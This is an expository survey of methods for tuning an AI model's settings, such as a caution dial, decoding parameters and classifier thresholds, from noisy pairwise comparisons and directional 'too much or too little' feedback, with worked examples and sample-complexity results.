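Suppose an assistant has a caution dial at 0.50 and a length dial at 0.60. The random direction is (0.6, −0.8), h is 0.1 and η is 0.02, so the rater compares a version at (0.56, 0.52) with one at (0.44, 0.68). If the rater prefers the longer, less cautious version, the dials move to 0.488 and 0.616.

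As in the Kiefer-Wolfowitz method, the steps lead uphill only on average. When the direction is at right angles to the slope, the two versions are about equally good, so those steps cancel out. The size of the average step depends on the response curve. If the rater's advantage over chance is proportional to the gap raised to the power p, the average step is proportional to the slope raised to the same power. (Jamieson and colleagues write p as κ − 1.) When p is 1, the average step shrinks automatically as w approaches the peak. With an error-free rater, p is 0 and the average step does not shrink with the slope.

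The number of comparisons needed for a utility loss of ε grows as follows:

| Rater | Curve may be nearly flat around the peak | Curvature has a positive lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong (p = 0) | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Logistic or linear response curve (p = 1) | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| General p of at least 1 | 1/ε^(4p) | 1/ε^(2p) |

When p = 1 and the curvature has a positive lower limit, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, so the loss after n comparisons is of order 1/√n. This matches the lower bounds, so no method can have a better rate without further assumptions about the curve. The dependence on the number of settings, d, is less settled, because Saha and colleagues' guarantee for this case grows with d³ while Shamir's lower bound grows with d².

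The guarantees also have practical weaknesses. For the basic method, Saha and colleagues prove only that at least one point it visits is good enough on average, and the operator does not know which one. The version for curves whose curvature has a positive lower limit avoids this problem by working in rounds. Each round starts where the last one ended, uses smaller steps and narrower pairs, and reduces the expected squared distance to the peak by at least a quarter. With a logistic rater, each round takes 16/9 as many comparisons as the one before, so the last round uses about 44% of the budget.

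The operator must also know the limits on the curvature and how steep the response curve is near zero. Even then, the published schedule would need about three trillion comparisons on the caution dial to guarantee a location error of around 0.01, whereas symmetric pairs with h = 0.25 need 2,500. Part of the difference arises because the method has to work on any smooth curve, not just a parabola, so its pairs narrow to a half-width of about 0.00025. Most of the rest comes from loose constants in the proof, so an operator would do better to find the step size by trial.

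*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) analyzes a similar method that compares the current point with one nearby point. Its error bound never reaches zero, because it contains a noise term that stays the same however many comparisons the operator makes. The actual error may not have such a floor. In the paper's simulations of a simple control system, with ten runs per method, the setting converged toward the known best value.

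### Measuring the slope

Relative gradient descent moves after every answer. An operator could instead stay in one place, collect many answers, estimate the slope accurately and only then move. For one setting, estimating the slope to within ε takes the 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ comparisons given earlier, depending on whether the curvature varies smoothly. Chen and colleagues showed in November 2026 that these figures become d²/ε³ and d²/ε⁴ for d settings. Their slope is the rate at which the probability of winning changes as the settings move away from their current values.

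Their method achieves these numbers, and they proved that no method can improve on the powers of d and ε. The lower bound holds even if the operator knows the response curve and chooses each pair after seeing all earlier answers.

The proof uses curves much like Shamir's. Each is a sloping line that fades back to zero at a distance of about m from the point of interest, so even widely separated settings can't give much information about the slope. One answer gives information at most proportional to m². Estimating the slope's d separate components from n answers therefore leaves a squared error of at least about d²/(nm²), and reducing that error to ε² takes at least about d²/(m²ε²) comparisons. A slope of size ε that disappears within a distance m requires a curvature of about ε/m, so if the curvature is limited, m can be as small as a multiple of ε, which gives a bound of about d²/ε⁴. If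 the curvature must also change gradually, m must be at least a multiple of √ε, and the bound falls to about d²/ε³.

These results assume some limit on how steep the slope can be. Chen and colleagues showed that without one, no number of comparisons fixed in advance can guarantee any accuracy. This is because a method can reach at most 2^n different conclusions from n one-bit answers, while the range of possible slopes is unbounded.

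Climbing the utility curve takes many such estimates. Their method needs on the order of d²/ε⁵ comparisons to reach a point where the slope is below ε if the curvature varies smoothly, and d²/ε⁶ if only the slope does. It does not require the curve to have a single peak, so the point it finds may not be the best setting.

### Tuning many settings at once

The factor d² appears in most of these results, and a simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose an assistant has d dials, each with its own parabola with k = 8, and the operator tunes them one by one with h = 0.25. Each dial gets n/d of the n comparisons and ends with a utility loss of d/n, so the total loss is d²/n. Reaching a total loss of 0.0004 takes 2,500 comparisons with one dial and 250,000 with ten. If the operator accepts a loss of 0.0004 on each of the ten dials, 25,000 comparisons are enough.

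Changing all the dials in every comparison could be more efficient, since each answer would carry information about all of them. The operator could change them in random combinations and separate their effects statistically. If the rater's noise stayed the same, the number of comparisons needed would grow with d instead of d². Shamir found an improvement of this kind, to a loss of order d/n, for noisy scores that come from ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. The general bound of d²/n allows for noise that grows with the distance of the tested settings. Two replies that differ in ten ways are probably harder to compare than two that differ in one, so an operator should not count on needing fewer comparisons.

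A more promising way to save comparisons exists when many of the settings hardly matter. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, assume that only j combinations of the d settings affect utility. Their method compares the current settings with a randomly altered version and keeps whichever the rater prefers. Parts of the alteration that don't affect utility don't affect the rater's answer either, so the number of comparisons needed depends on j instead of d, even though the operator never learns which combinations matter. If the rater is right with probability at least 1/2 + p, for a fixed p > 0, the method takes on the order of j/(p²ε²) comparisons to reach a slope below ε.

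For raters who become less reliable near ties, El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues give a figure of j²/ε⁴. With 100 settings (d) and three combinations that matter (j), j² is 9 while d² is 10,000. But the rater must give a confidence score between −1 and 1 that is usually close to zero when the two candidates are nearly equal. A rater who always names a winner does not meet this condition, and the figures of d²/ε⁵ and d²/ε⁶ from Chen and colleagues apply instead. This suggests that it is useful to let raters say when they are unsure. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues present the assumption that only j combinations matter as an idealization that real problems may not satisfy exactly.

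### Raters who stay reliable near ties

Far fewer comparisons are needed when they contain no errors. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, showed that finding the direction of steepest improvement to within ε takes at most on the order of d log(d/ε) error-free comparisons, and at least on the order of d log(1/ε). For ten settings and an ε of 0.01, the upper figure is about 70, leaving out constants, whereas the figure for measuring the slope with a logistic rater, d²/ε³, is 100 million. The two tasks are not quite the same, since error-free answers reveal the direction of the slope but not its steepness. The answers also have to come from a single utility curve. Chen and colleagues showed that if raters disagree, even error-free answers may not reveal which direction is an improvement for the group.

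Error-free comparisons are almost as useful as exact scores. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, studied utility curves that have no false peaks but may be nearly flat at the top. They measure the difficulty of the task by A = LR²/ε, where L is the largest curvature, R is the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and ε is the target loss. With d settings to tune, the best methods that use exact scores need on the order of d√A queries. Earlier comparison methods needed about dA or d². Richtárik and Mahran reduced this to d√A, apart from logarithms, and showed that nothing better is possible when A lies between 32 and d². For 100 settings and A = 1,000, d√A is about 3,200, compared with 100,000 for dA and 10,000 for d².

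Fast methods of this kind normally adjust their steps to the steepness of the slope, which comparisons do not reveal, so the new method uses only directions. In each round, it tests small changes to estimate the uphill direction, adds that direction to a running total of the earlier ones, and searches along a line. It then searches a plane containing the starting point, the best point on that line and the running total.

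The method also works if the rater's chance of answering correctly always stays a fixed amount above one half, because the operator can repeat each question and take the majority answer. It fails if the answers become nearly random when two settings are close to tied, because the method has to compare some settings that are almost identical. When A is only 100, the search of the plane has to be accurate to about 5 × 10⁻²³ times LR². With the curvature of the caution dial and a starting distance of 1, settling one comparison that close would take more than 10⁴³ answers from a logistic rater.

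Richtárik and Mahran leave open how many comparisons are needed with such a rater. For curves with a positive lower limit on the curvature, the known methods and lower bounds have the same power of ε. For curves that may be nearly flat around the peak, relative gradient descent takes on the order of d²/ε³ comparisons with a logistic rater, while Shamir's lower bound is of order d²/ε². At a target loss of 0.01, the two differ by a factor of about 100.

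## Does it help to ask "too much or too little?" instead?

The limits described so far apply to raters who say which of two settings is better. An operator can instead show the rater the output of a single setting and ask whether it is too cautious or not cautious enough. The probability that the rater answers "too cautious" rises as the setting becomes more cautious, so the operator looks for the setting where that probability crosses 50% rather than for a peak in the rater's preference.

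Asking "too much or too little?" helps because a curve is flat at its peak but can be steep where it crosses 50%. Suppose the best setting on the caution dial is again 0.40 and the log-odds of a rater answering "too cautious" at setting x are 4(x − 0.40). Raters then answer "too cautious" 50% of the time at 0.40, 51% at 0.41 and 60% at 0.50. Near the crossing, each 0.01 on the dial changes the share by one percentage point, a slope of β = 1. In a direct comparison of 0.41 with 0.40, the better setting wins only 50.01% of the time.

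### A symmetric pair asks the same question

A symmetric pair with a half-width of 0.25 gives the same probabilities. A rater who prefers the lower setting of a pair centered on x is in effect saying that x is too cautious. On any single-peaked curve that falls equally fast on both sides, the better setting is the one nearer the peak, which is the lower one whenever x is above the peak. Both questions therefore have the same balance point, and on a parabola the directional question has no better rate than the pair.

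The two methods differ on a lopsided curve because symmetric pairs require the operator to choose a half-width, trading bias against random error, while the directional question has no half-width. On the lopsided dial described earlier, a precision of 0.01 requires about 53,000 comparisons with symmetric pairs, but about 2,500 directional answers with a slope of 1.

This doesn't contradict the lower bounds in the last section, because the rater is supplying a different kind of information. But a rater who judges a reply too cautious by imagining a slightly bolder one is still comparing a narrow pair. With an imagined half-width of 0.05, the slope on the original dial would be 0.2 instead of 1, and a precision of 0.01 would take 62,500 answers. The directional question saves effort only if raters recognize too much caution more directly than by imagining such a comparison.

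### The Robbins-Monro method

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, showed how to find the point where an unknown rising function reaches a chosen value when every reading is noisy. They also applied the method to yes-or-no responses. On the caution dial it works like this:

1. Start at the best available guess, x₁.
2. Show the rater output from the current setting, x_t. Record y_t = 1 for "too cautious" and y_t = 0 for "not cautious enough".
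3. Move to x_(t+1) = x_t + a_t(1/2 − y_t).
4. Repeat with a smaller step size a_t.

If a_t = 1/t, the tenth answer moves the dial by 0.05 and the hundredth by 0.005. At 0.50, where 60% of the answers are "too cautious", the average move is −0.1a_t, toward the target. As in the Kiefer-Wolfowitz method, published a year later, the step sizes must add up to infinity. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise dies away. The sequence 1/t meets both conditions. Unlike in the Kiefer-Wolfowitz method, the operator doesn't need a sequence of half-widths.

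Robbins and Monro proved that the method converges but did not say how fast. Chung, in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, later showed how to choose the steps and proved that the error, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. With the best steps, a_t = 1/(βt), the typical location error after n answers is

1 / (2β√n).

With β = 1, this reaches 0.01 after 2,500 answers. The rate stays the same even if the utility curve is lopsided or its curvature jumps, as long as the share of "too cautious" answers crosses 50% at a positive slope.

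The operator rarely knows β, and the method is much more sensitive to steps that are too small than to steps that are too large. In Lai and Yuan (2021), in *Stochastic Approximation*, a review of the field, the formula for the error variance contains the factor

1 / (r(2 − r)),

where r is the slope the operator assumed, divided by the true one. Assuming half the true slope doubles the steps and raises the variance by a third. Assuming twice the true slope halves the steps, and the factor becomes infinite, which means that the error no longer shrinks as fast as 1/√n. A safer approach is to take larger steps that shrink more slowly than 1/t and then average all the settings visited. As Lai and Yuan explain, this average can be as accurate as if the operator had known the slope.

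Asking "too much or too little?" can also give live users better settings during the search. A search for a peak has to test settings well away from the best guess, but a search for a crossing point can test settings that approach the target as quickly as the estimate does. With the best step sizes, the sum of the tested settings' squared location errors grows only like ln(n)/(4β²). On the caution dial, the total utility loss is about 8 over 2,500 answers, or 0.003 per answer, excluding the loss from a poor start. Symmetric pairs with a half-width of 0.25 reach the same final precision with an average loss of 0.25. Averaging with larger steps gives up part of this advantage.

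### Probabilistic bisection

If the rater never made mistakes, the search could be much faster. Each question in an ordinary binary search tests the middle of the remaining range, and the answer rules out half of it, so ten questions are enough to find one setting in 1,000. If the rater is fallible, one wrong answer can rule out the half that contains the target.

Probabilistic bisection avoids this by never discarding any possible location of the target. It keeps a probability distribution over these locations and revises it after every answer. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes the standard version, in which the rater is right with a known probability p at every setting. The operator asks about the median of the distribution, then multiplies the density on the side the answer favors by 2p and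 the density on the other side by 2(1 − p). This is Bayes' rule, and the total stays at 1 because each side held half of the probability.

Suppose p is 0.75 and every setting is equally likely at first. The operator asks about 0.50, and the rater answers "too cautious". The density below 0.50 rises by half and the density above it falls by half, so the lower half of the dial now holds 75% of the probability. The new median is 0.33, and the operator asks about it next. If the rater answers "not cautious enough", the median moves to 0.44.

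| Part of the dial | At the start | After "too cautious" at 0.50 | After "not cautious enough" at 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 33.3% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | 16.7% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.50 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Next setting to test | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The upper half of the dial lost probability after the first answer and regained some after the second. If the first answer was a mistake, later answers can correct it.

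Information theory sets a minimum number of questions. If the rater is wrong 25% of the time, an answer carries at most

1 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 = 0.19 bits.

Identifying one of 1,000 settings takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1000), so a reliable search needs at least about 53 questions. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) quotes a 1974 result by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which implies that about 84 questions on average are enough for a 95% chance of finding the right setting.

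As with the golden-section search in the last section, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of answers, so each extra decimal place takes only about 18 more questions. Binary search can also find the weights a classifier should give to different mistakes, as a later section describes.

### Why the fast rate disappears near the target

The exponential rate depends on the rater being right 75% of the time at every setting, including those almost indistinguishable from the best one. On the caution dial, the rater is right 60% of the time at 0.50 but only 51% of the time at 0.41. An answer at 0.41 carries about 0.0003 bits of information about which side the target is on, roughly 1/650 as much as an answer from a rater who is right 75% of the time.

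An operator who ignores this will become overconfident. An answer that is right 75% of the time justifies multiplying the odds by 3, but one that is right 51% of the time justifies multiplying them by only 1.04. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, warn that the unmodified method then tests too many settings close to the crossing point, and its probability distribution does not converge on the target.

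Frazier and colleagues fix this by repeating each question until the answers are clear enough. After m answers about the same setting, the operator subtracts the number of "not cautious enough" answers from the number of "too cautious" ones. The test stops when the difference, in either direction, reaches

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. The verdict is then right with a probability of at least 1 − γ/2, so γ = 0.5 guarantees 75%. The operator revises the distribution using a slightly lower probability than the guaranteed one.

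The error now shrinks exponentially with the number of settings tested, but the tests get longer as the settings approach the target. With γ = 0.5, a verdict at 0.50 on the caution dial takes roughly 300 answers, and one at 0.41 takes more than 50,000. Frazier and colleagues proved that if the rater's advantage over chance is proportional to the distance from the target, the median's error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n counts every answer. An average of the tested settings that gives more weight to those with longer tests can come as close to the 1/√n rate as the operator likes. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of answers only if the rater's accuracy doesn't fall toward chance near the target, as might happen if the system's behavior changed abruptly there.

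Rodriguez and Ludkovski found that the repeated tests perform poorly when few questions can be asked, despite a convergence rate close to 1/√n. They prefer to ask each question a fixed number of times, estimate the rater's accuracy from the majority, and choose the next setting partly at random instead of always taking the median.

Gretta and Price define the task so that near-ties matter less. Their operator has N settings in order and accepts any place where the probability of a positive answer passes within ε of the target rate τ. The number of answers needed is then about

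2τ(1 − τ) ln(N) / ε².

For 1,000 settings and a target of 50%, getting within 10 percentage points takes about 350 answers, and within one point about 35,000. The 35,000 is far above the 2,500 for Robbins-Monro, mainly because it covers the worst case, in which the share is 49% at every setting below the target and 51% at every setting above. On the caution dial, distant settings give much clearer answers. Another reason for the gap is that the 2,500 is for a typical error, not a guaranteed one.

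Their algorithm runs the Bayesian search for most of the budget and then picks a few candidates from the settings it visited. They proved that the search spends a predictable share of its time at acceptable settings, even if it never settles on a single setting. In simulations with a billion settings, the algorithm used less than half as many answers as a binary search that repeats each question. An earlier algorithm with the same theoretical growth rate would beat simple repetition only with more than 10 to the power of 10¹¹ settings.

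### Staircases and target rates

Researchers who study hearing use a simpler method called a staircase. They lower the volume of a tone by one step each time the listener hears it and raise it by one step each time the listener doesn't. The volume ends up moving up and down around the level that the listener hears half the time. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, recommends continuing until the direction has changed at least six or eight times, then averaging the volumes at those changes.

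A staircase can also settle at other rates. Suppose the researcher lowers the volume only after two positive answers in a row and raises it after any negative one. If p is the probability of a positive answer, the two moves are equally likely when p² = 1/2, which gives a rate of 70.7%. Requiring three positive answers gives 79.4%, and requiring four gives 84.1%.

Unequal steps make any rate possible. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, balances the moves so that

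p × (step down) = (1 − p) × (step up).

For a rate of 75%, the upward step is three times the downward step. In Kaernbach's simulations, this method needed about 10% fewer trials than the rule based on two positive answers in a row.

An operator can use the same balance to make a safety filter refuse a target share of safe prompts, such as 4%. The operator tests safe prompts one at a time, raising the blocking threshold by 24 small steps after each refusal and lowering it by one step after each answer. The moves balance when the filter refuses 4% of the prompts. On the prompts that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used, this would happen at a threshold of about 0.765. An operator who already has the filter's scores for many safe prompts can calculate the threshold directly. The staircase is useful when each result requires a new run or a person's judgment.

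A low target rate is harder to hit than 50% if the setting has to be precise, but easier if the rate has to be precise. If the share of positive answers follows a logistic curve, finding the setting to within a given distance takes about 6.5 times as many answers at 4% as at 50%, because the curve is flatter at 4%. But with well-chosen Robbins-Monro steps, bringing the rate to within one percentage point takes only about 380 answers at 4%, compared with 2,500 at 50%.

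A staircase with fixed steps never settles on one setting, but it can follow a changing target, for instance if raters become less tolerant of refusals over time. Raters who notice the pattern may start to anticipate the next setting, so Levitt suggests running two staircases at once and switching between them at random. The only essential assumption is that the probability of a positive answer rises steadily with the setting, at least in the region tested. The method can't determine whether 4% is the right rate.

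### When the directional question fails

To answer "too much or too little?", raters need to know what the dial does. A rater who reads a clumsy reply may not know whether the sampling temperature is too high or too low, but can still say which of two replies is better. If half the raters guess at random, the slope at the crossing halves, and the operator needs four times as many answers. The same happens if a quarter of raters consistently get the direction wrong. If more than half get it wrong, the search moves away from the best setting.

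The directional question also fails when the utility curve has more than one peak. Users might like short replies and long ones but dislike those in between. If raters judge by whether a small change would help, the search will end at the short peak or the long one depending on whether it starts with fairly short or fairly long replies. Raters can't tell from either search alone which peak is higher, but they can find out by comparing the two final settings directly.

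Even with one peak and well-informed raters, the boundary between "too much" and "too little" may not be at the peak. Food companies have run into this because they often ask tasters whether a product is too sweet, not sweet enough or just right. Popper and Kroll, in *Goldilocks would approve*, describe a 1998 study by Epler, Chambers and Kemp in which people tasted five lemonades. Their answers about sweetness put the ideal sugar concentration at about 9.5%, but their ratings of how much they liked each drink put it at about 10.5%. A separate group compared those two versions and preferred the sweeter one. In another study, the same kind of question about a fruit drink gave a sweetener level 20% below the one people liked most.

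Epler and colleagues suggested that people call a drink too sweet, even when they enjoy it, because they think sugar is unhealthy. A later test of this explanation was inconclusive. Popper and Kroll also note that people nearly always say they want more of some things, such as cheese on a pizza, even when adding more makes them like the product less. The words "caution" and "helpfulness" may be similarly loaded for raters of AI systems.

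Directional answers can also lead to the wrong setting because they don't record how much each error matters. Suppose the ideal caution setting is 0.30 for 80% of prompts and 0.80 for the other 20%, and utility follows the same parabola around each ideal. Average utility peaks at 0.40. But at any setting between 0.30 and 0.80, raters who judge direction perfectly will call four in five replies too cautious, so the search ends at 0.30.

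Comparing a symmetric pair of settings can reveal such a shift. If a directional search ends at 0.30 on the original caution dial and the peak is at 0.40, the operator can compare 0.05 with 0.55. The upper setting will win about 60% of the time, and 100 comparisons will usually be enough to notice. It's better to use different raters for this check, because answering directional questions may change how people judge the settings. Popper and Kroll describe a study of dairy desserts in which people who answered "just right" questions gave different overall ratings from people who rated only how much they liked the product.

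## How has this been done on AI systems, and with what results?

Search engines were among the first systems that operators tuned from users' comparisons. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) studied how to set the weights that an engine gives to different features of a web page, such as how often the searched words appear in it. Users rarely score a list of results, but they click on some of them. An operator can therefore compare two versions of the engine by mixing their results into one list and seeing which version gets more clicks.

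In a bandit problem, a gambler tries to win as much as possible from a set of slot machines ("bandits") while finding out which one pays best. In a dueling bandit problem, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. The operator of a search engine is in a similar position, because the engine has to serve its users well while the operator is tuning it.

The method that Yue and Joachims proposed is called dueling bandit gradient descent. Starting from some list of weights, w, the operator repeats three steps:

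1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Compare w with w + δu.
3. If w + δu wins, move to w + γu. Otherwise, stay at w.

The rival is a distance δ away, and the weights move a smaller distance, γ, after the rival wins. If a point falls outside the allowed range, the operator uses the nearest allowed point.

Suppose the caution dial's best setting is 0.40 and dueling bandit gradient descent is currently at 0.60, with δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.02. The rival is either 0.40 or 0.80. A rival at 0.40 wins 54% of the time, and when it wins, the dial moves to 0.58. A rival at 0.80 wins 38% of the time, and when it wins, the dial moves to 0.62. The average move is 0.0016 toward the best setting. Relative gradient descent with h = 0.2 would compare 0.40 with 0.80 every time and move the dial 0.0062 on average. But dueling bandit gradient descent always includes the operator's current best guess as one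 of the two settings users see.

Yue and Joachims measured users' loss during the search by the share who would have preferred the best possible engine to the versions they saw. They proved that the average excess loss over n comparisons shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), a rate that Kumagai's later method improves on. They tested their method on simulated users whose preferences came from a standard measure of ranking quality.

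### Preferential Bayesian optimization

With dueling bandit gradient descent, the operator takes at most one step after each answer and never uses that answer again. Preferential Bayesian optimization instead keeps all the answers and fits a model of the whole utility curve to them. This takes more computation, but it suits cases where comparisons are scarce. Besides the model, the method needs a formula for how likely each answer is and a rule for choosing the next pair to compare.

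The usual model is a Gaussian process. It treats the utility of each setting as an unknown number and assumes that all these numbers follow a joint normal distribution, in which nearby settings have similar utilities. A common formula for the correlation between the utilities of x and x′ is

exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ, the length scale, determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The model gives an estimate of the utility at every setting, including untested ones, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

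According to *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the formula for the answers, or likelihood, is usually Thurstone's response curve, which Chu and Ghahramani introduced for this purpose in 2005. The software estimates the rater's noise, λ, from the answers. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihood with the Gaussian process. The result is no longer exactly normal, so the software uses a normal approximation.

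One rule for choosing the next pair is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO(a, b) = E[max{u(a), u(b)}].

If the model's estimates for the two settings are μ_a and μ_b, the standard deviation of the difference in utility is s, and z = (μ_a − μ_b)/s, this equals

μ_a Φ(z) + μ_b Φ(−z) + s φ(z),

where φ is the normal density. The first two terms favor settings with high estimates. The last favors pairs whose order is uncertain.

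Another rule, the knowledge gradient, chooses the pair that is expected to raise the estimated utility of the recommended setting the most. To find that pair, the software simulates an update for each possible answer to every pair and works out which setting it would then recommend. These simulations make the knowledge gradient slower to compute than EUBO.

### One round on the caution dial

Suppose the operator considers only four settings: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Before any comparisons, the model gives each a utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The length scale is 0.3 and the rater's noise λ is 0.5. The operator first compares 0.2 with 0.8, and the rater prefers 0.2.

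The model now raises its estimates for 0.2 and for 0.4, which nobody has tested, because 0.4 is closer to the winner than to the loser. The software then calculates EUBO for all six pairs to choose the next one. The value is 0.59 for 0.2 and 0.4, 0.57 for 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.54 for repeating the first comparison. Pairs without 0.2 score 0.31 or less. The operator therefore compares 0.2 with 0.4, and 0.4 wins.

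| Setting | Estimate at the start | After 0.2 beats 0.8 | After 0.4 beats 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.29 |

After two answers, the model recommends 0.4, which is the best setting. The second answer also raised the estimate for 0.6, because a win for 0.4 over 0.2 suggests that utility rises toward higher settings.

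The knowledge gradient would have chosen 0.2 and 0.6 for the second comparison, with an expected gain of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for 0.2 and 0.4. If 0.6 had won, the model would have recommended 0.4, an untested value between the two.

Two answers are this informative because the model assumes that utility changes smoothly over a distance the operator has specified. That assumption makes sharp bumps at the peak very unlikely, and those bumps cause the worst-case limits described earlier. If the assumption is wrong, the model's uncertainty estimates will be too low.

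The rule for choosing pairs may matter less than expected from its mathematics. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested several rules in simulations with two error-free comparisons per round, scoring the best setting found so far on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of EUBO scored 0.844 after eight rounds and 0.939 after 16, compared with 0.828 and 0.919 for random pairs. A separate rule chose which settings to try, so the pair rules only determined which of the tried settings to compare.

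### Feedback in sentences

A comparison yields at most one bit of information, so a model that starts with no answers improves slowly. LILO, Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, addresses this by letting the user write in ordinary language. In each round, the software tries a batch of settings and a language model asks the user questions about the results. The language model then uses everything the user has written so far to predict which result the user would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. The software fits a Gaussian process to these predictions and uses it to help choose the next batch.

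A user can settle many comparisons with one sentence. For example, a user who writes that speed matters far more than size has in effect answered every comparison between a fast, large system and a slow, small one. In three of the test problems, the language model's predictions matched the simulated user's preferences 85% of the time in the first round and more than 90% later.

The table shows the best utility found after eight rounds on those three problems, which have eight settings each and differ in what the user wants. Every method received two pieces of feedback per round.

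| What the user wants | Sentences (LILO) | Comparisons | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results close to an ideal point | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| High results, with smoothly varying gains | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| High results, with little gain above a threshold | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Across ten problems, LILO, which used one message per round, could do better than methods that used 8 to 16 comparisons per round, mainly in the early rounds. Its advantage faded over 16 rounds, and in some cases the methods that used comparisons or scores overtook it.

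The users were language models given a written description of the utility function, so they could explain exactly which outcomes they were meant to prefer. Real users often can't explain their preferences, which is a main reason for asking them to compare options. On the other hand, the comparisons in these tests contained no errors, and real comparisons would.

### What the trials measured

Most trials on AI systems have measured whether the outputs improved. Few have measured how close the chosen setting came to the best one, which requires knowing the best one in advance.

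| What the operator tuned | Comparisons | Raters | Measure of the setting's own precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier threshold, in simulation | 28 at the finest tolerance | Error-free formula | Yes |
| Classifier threshold, in a user study | 20 | Ten people | No |
| Four decoding settings | Up to 30, or written feedback | AI models | No |
| Prompt, with simulated users | 10 to 120 in the published examples | Logistic formula | No |
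| Prompt, with an AI judge | 50 per round on one benchmark | AI judge | Partly, by rank among 20 prompts |
| Weights for merging models | 100 or 500 | AI models and one person | Only in a separate simulation |
| Steering strength of a chatbot | No fixed number | 14 people | No |

### Decoding settings

Decoding settings control how a language model turns its probabilities into text. Kobalczyk and colleagues used LILO to tune four of them for a model that summarizes news articles: the temperature, a cut-off that excludes unlikely words, the maximum length, and a penalty for repetition. In each of five rounds, they tried four combinations of settings on three new articles. One AI model wrote feedback on the summaries, and another turned the feedback into comparisons.

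On 20 unseen articles, LILO did as well as preferential Bayesian optimization when the latter received six error-free comparisons per round, one for every pair among the four summaries. With two or four comparisons per round, Bayesian optimization was usually slower than LILO in the first round or two. All of these methods did much better than random search.

The AI model that gave the feedback could see most of the quality measures behind the final score and was instructed to follow them, so its feedback was probably more reliable than a person's would be. The score combined overlap with a reference summary, readability, length and lack of repetition, so the trial measured the quality of the summaries but not how far the chosen temperature was from the best one. With four settings, there may be no single best combination, because a lower temperature and a stricter cut-off both make the text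 more predictable and can partly replace each other.

### A classifier's threshold

The most direct work on precision concerns classifiers, such as a program that flags possible cancers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, wanted to find out how much worse a doctor considers a missed cancer than a false alarm. They call this task metric elicitation. In the simplest version, the doctor's utility is

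(1 − a) × (share of true positives) + a × (share of true negatives),

and the weight a is unknown. It is also the best threshold. If a patient has cancer with probability p, flagging the patient earns (1 − a)p on average, and not flagging earns a(1 − p). Flagging is better when p is at least a. Finding the weight therefore sets the threshold, and the doctor never has to state either number.

The doctor compares two confusion matrices, which are tables of how many sick and healthy patients a classifier gets right and wrong. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the doctor's utility climbs to a single peak and then falls, so a form of binary search can find the peak. Each round takes four comparisons, between neighboring pairs of five evenly spaced thresholds, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If 0.5 beats both 0.25 and 0.75, for example, the peak lies between those two, which halves the range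 left to search.

The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision. This rate depends on the favorable assumption that the rater can answer wrongly only when the difference in utility is below some limit. A rater with a logistic response curve would also make mistakes on larger differences, and a binary search cannot undo an early mistake.

Even with the favorable assumption, the error can't fall below an amount proportional to the square root of the smallest difference a rater can detect, because quality levels off near its peak. On the caution dial, a rater who can't detect differences in quality below 0.01 can't distinguish the best setting from one 0.05 away.

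Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters whose true weights they knew. They expressed the balance between the two weights as an angle from 0 to π/2 radians, so reaching a tolerance of 0.02 takes seven rounds, or 28 comparisons. On artificial data, the method recovered the weights to within about 0.01. On real data it often failed, even though the simulated raters followed their weights exactly. The table shows the share of 28 sets of weights that the search missed with one version of the classifier.

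| Tolerance (radians) | Dataset with 19,020 cases | Dataset with 569 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 57% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.08 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 7% |

The failures came from having too few test cases. In a small dataset, two nearby thresholds may lead to the same decision for every patient. Their confusion matrices are then identical, so no rater could say which is better. An operator who wants a precise threshold therefore needs enough test cases as well as enough comparisons.

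Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the method on ten people, half of whom had no knowledge of machine learning, using a classifier for breast cancer. Participants saw each pair of confusion matrices as flow charts and bar charts, with the numbers out of 100 patients. The search stopped when the range was narrower than 0.05, which takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons.

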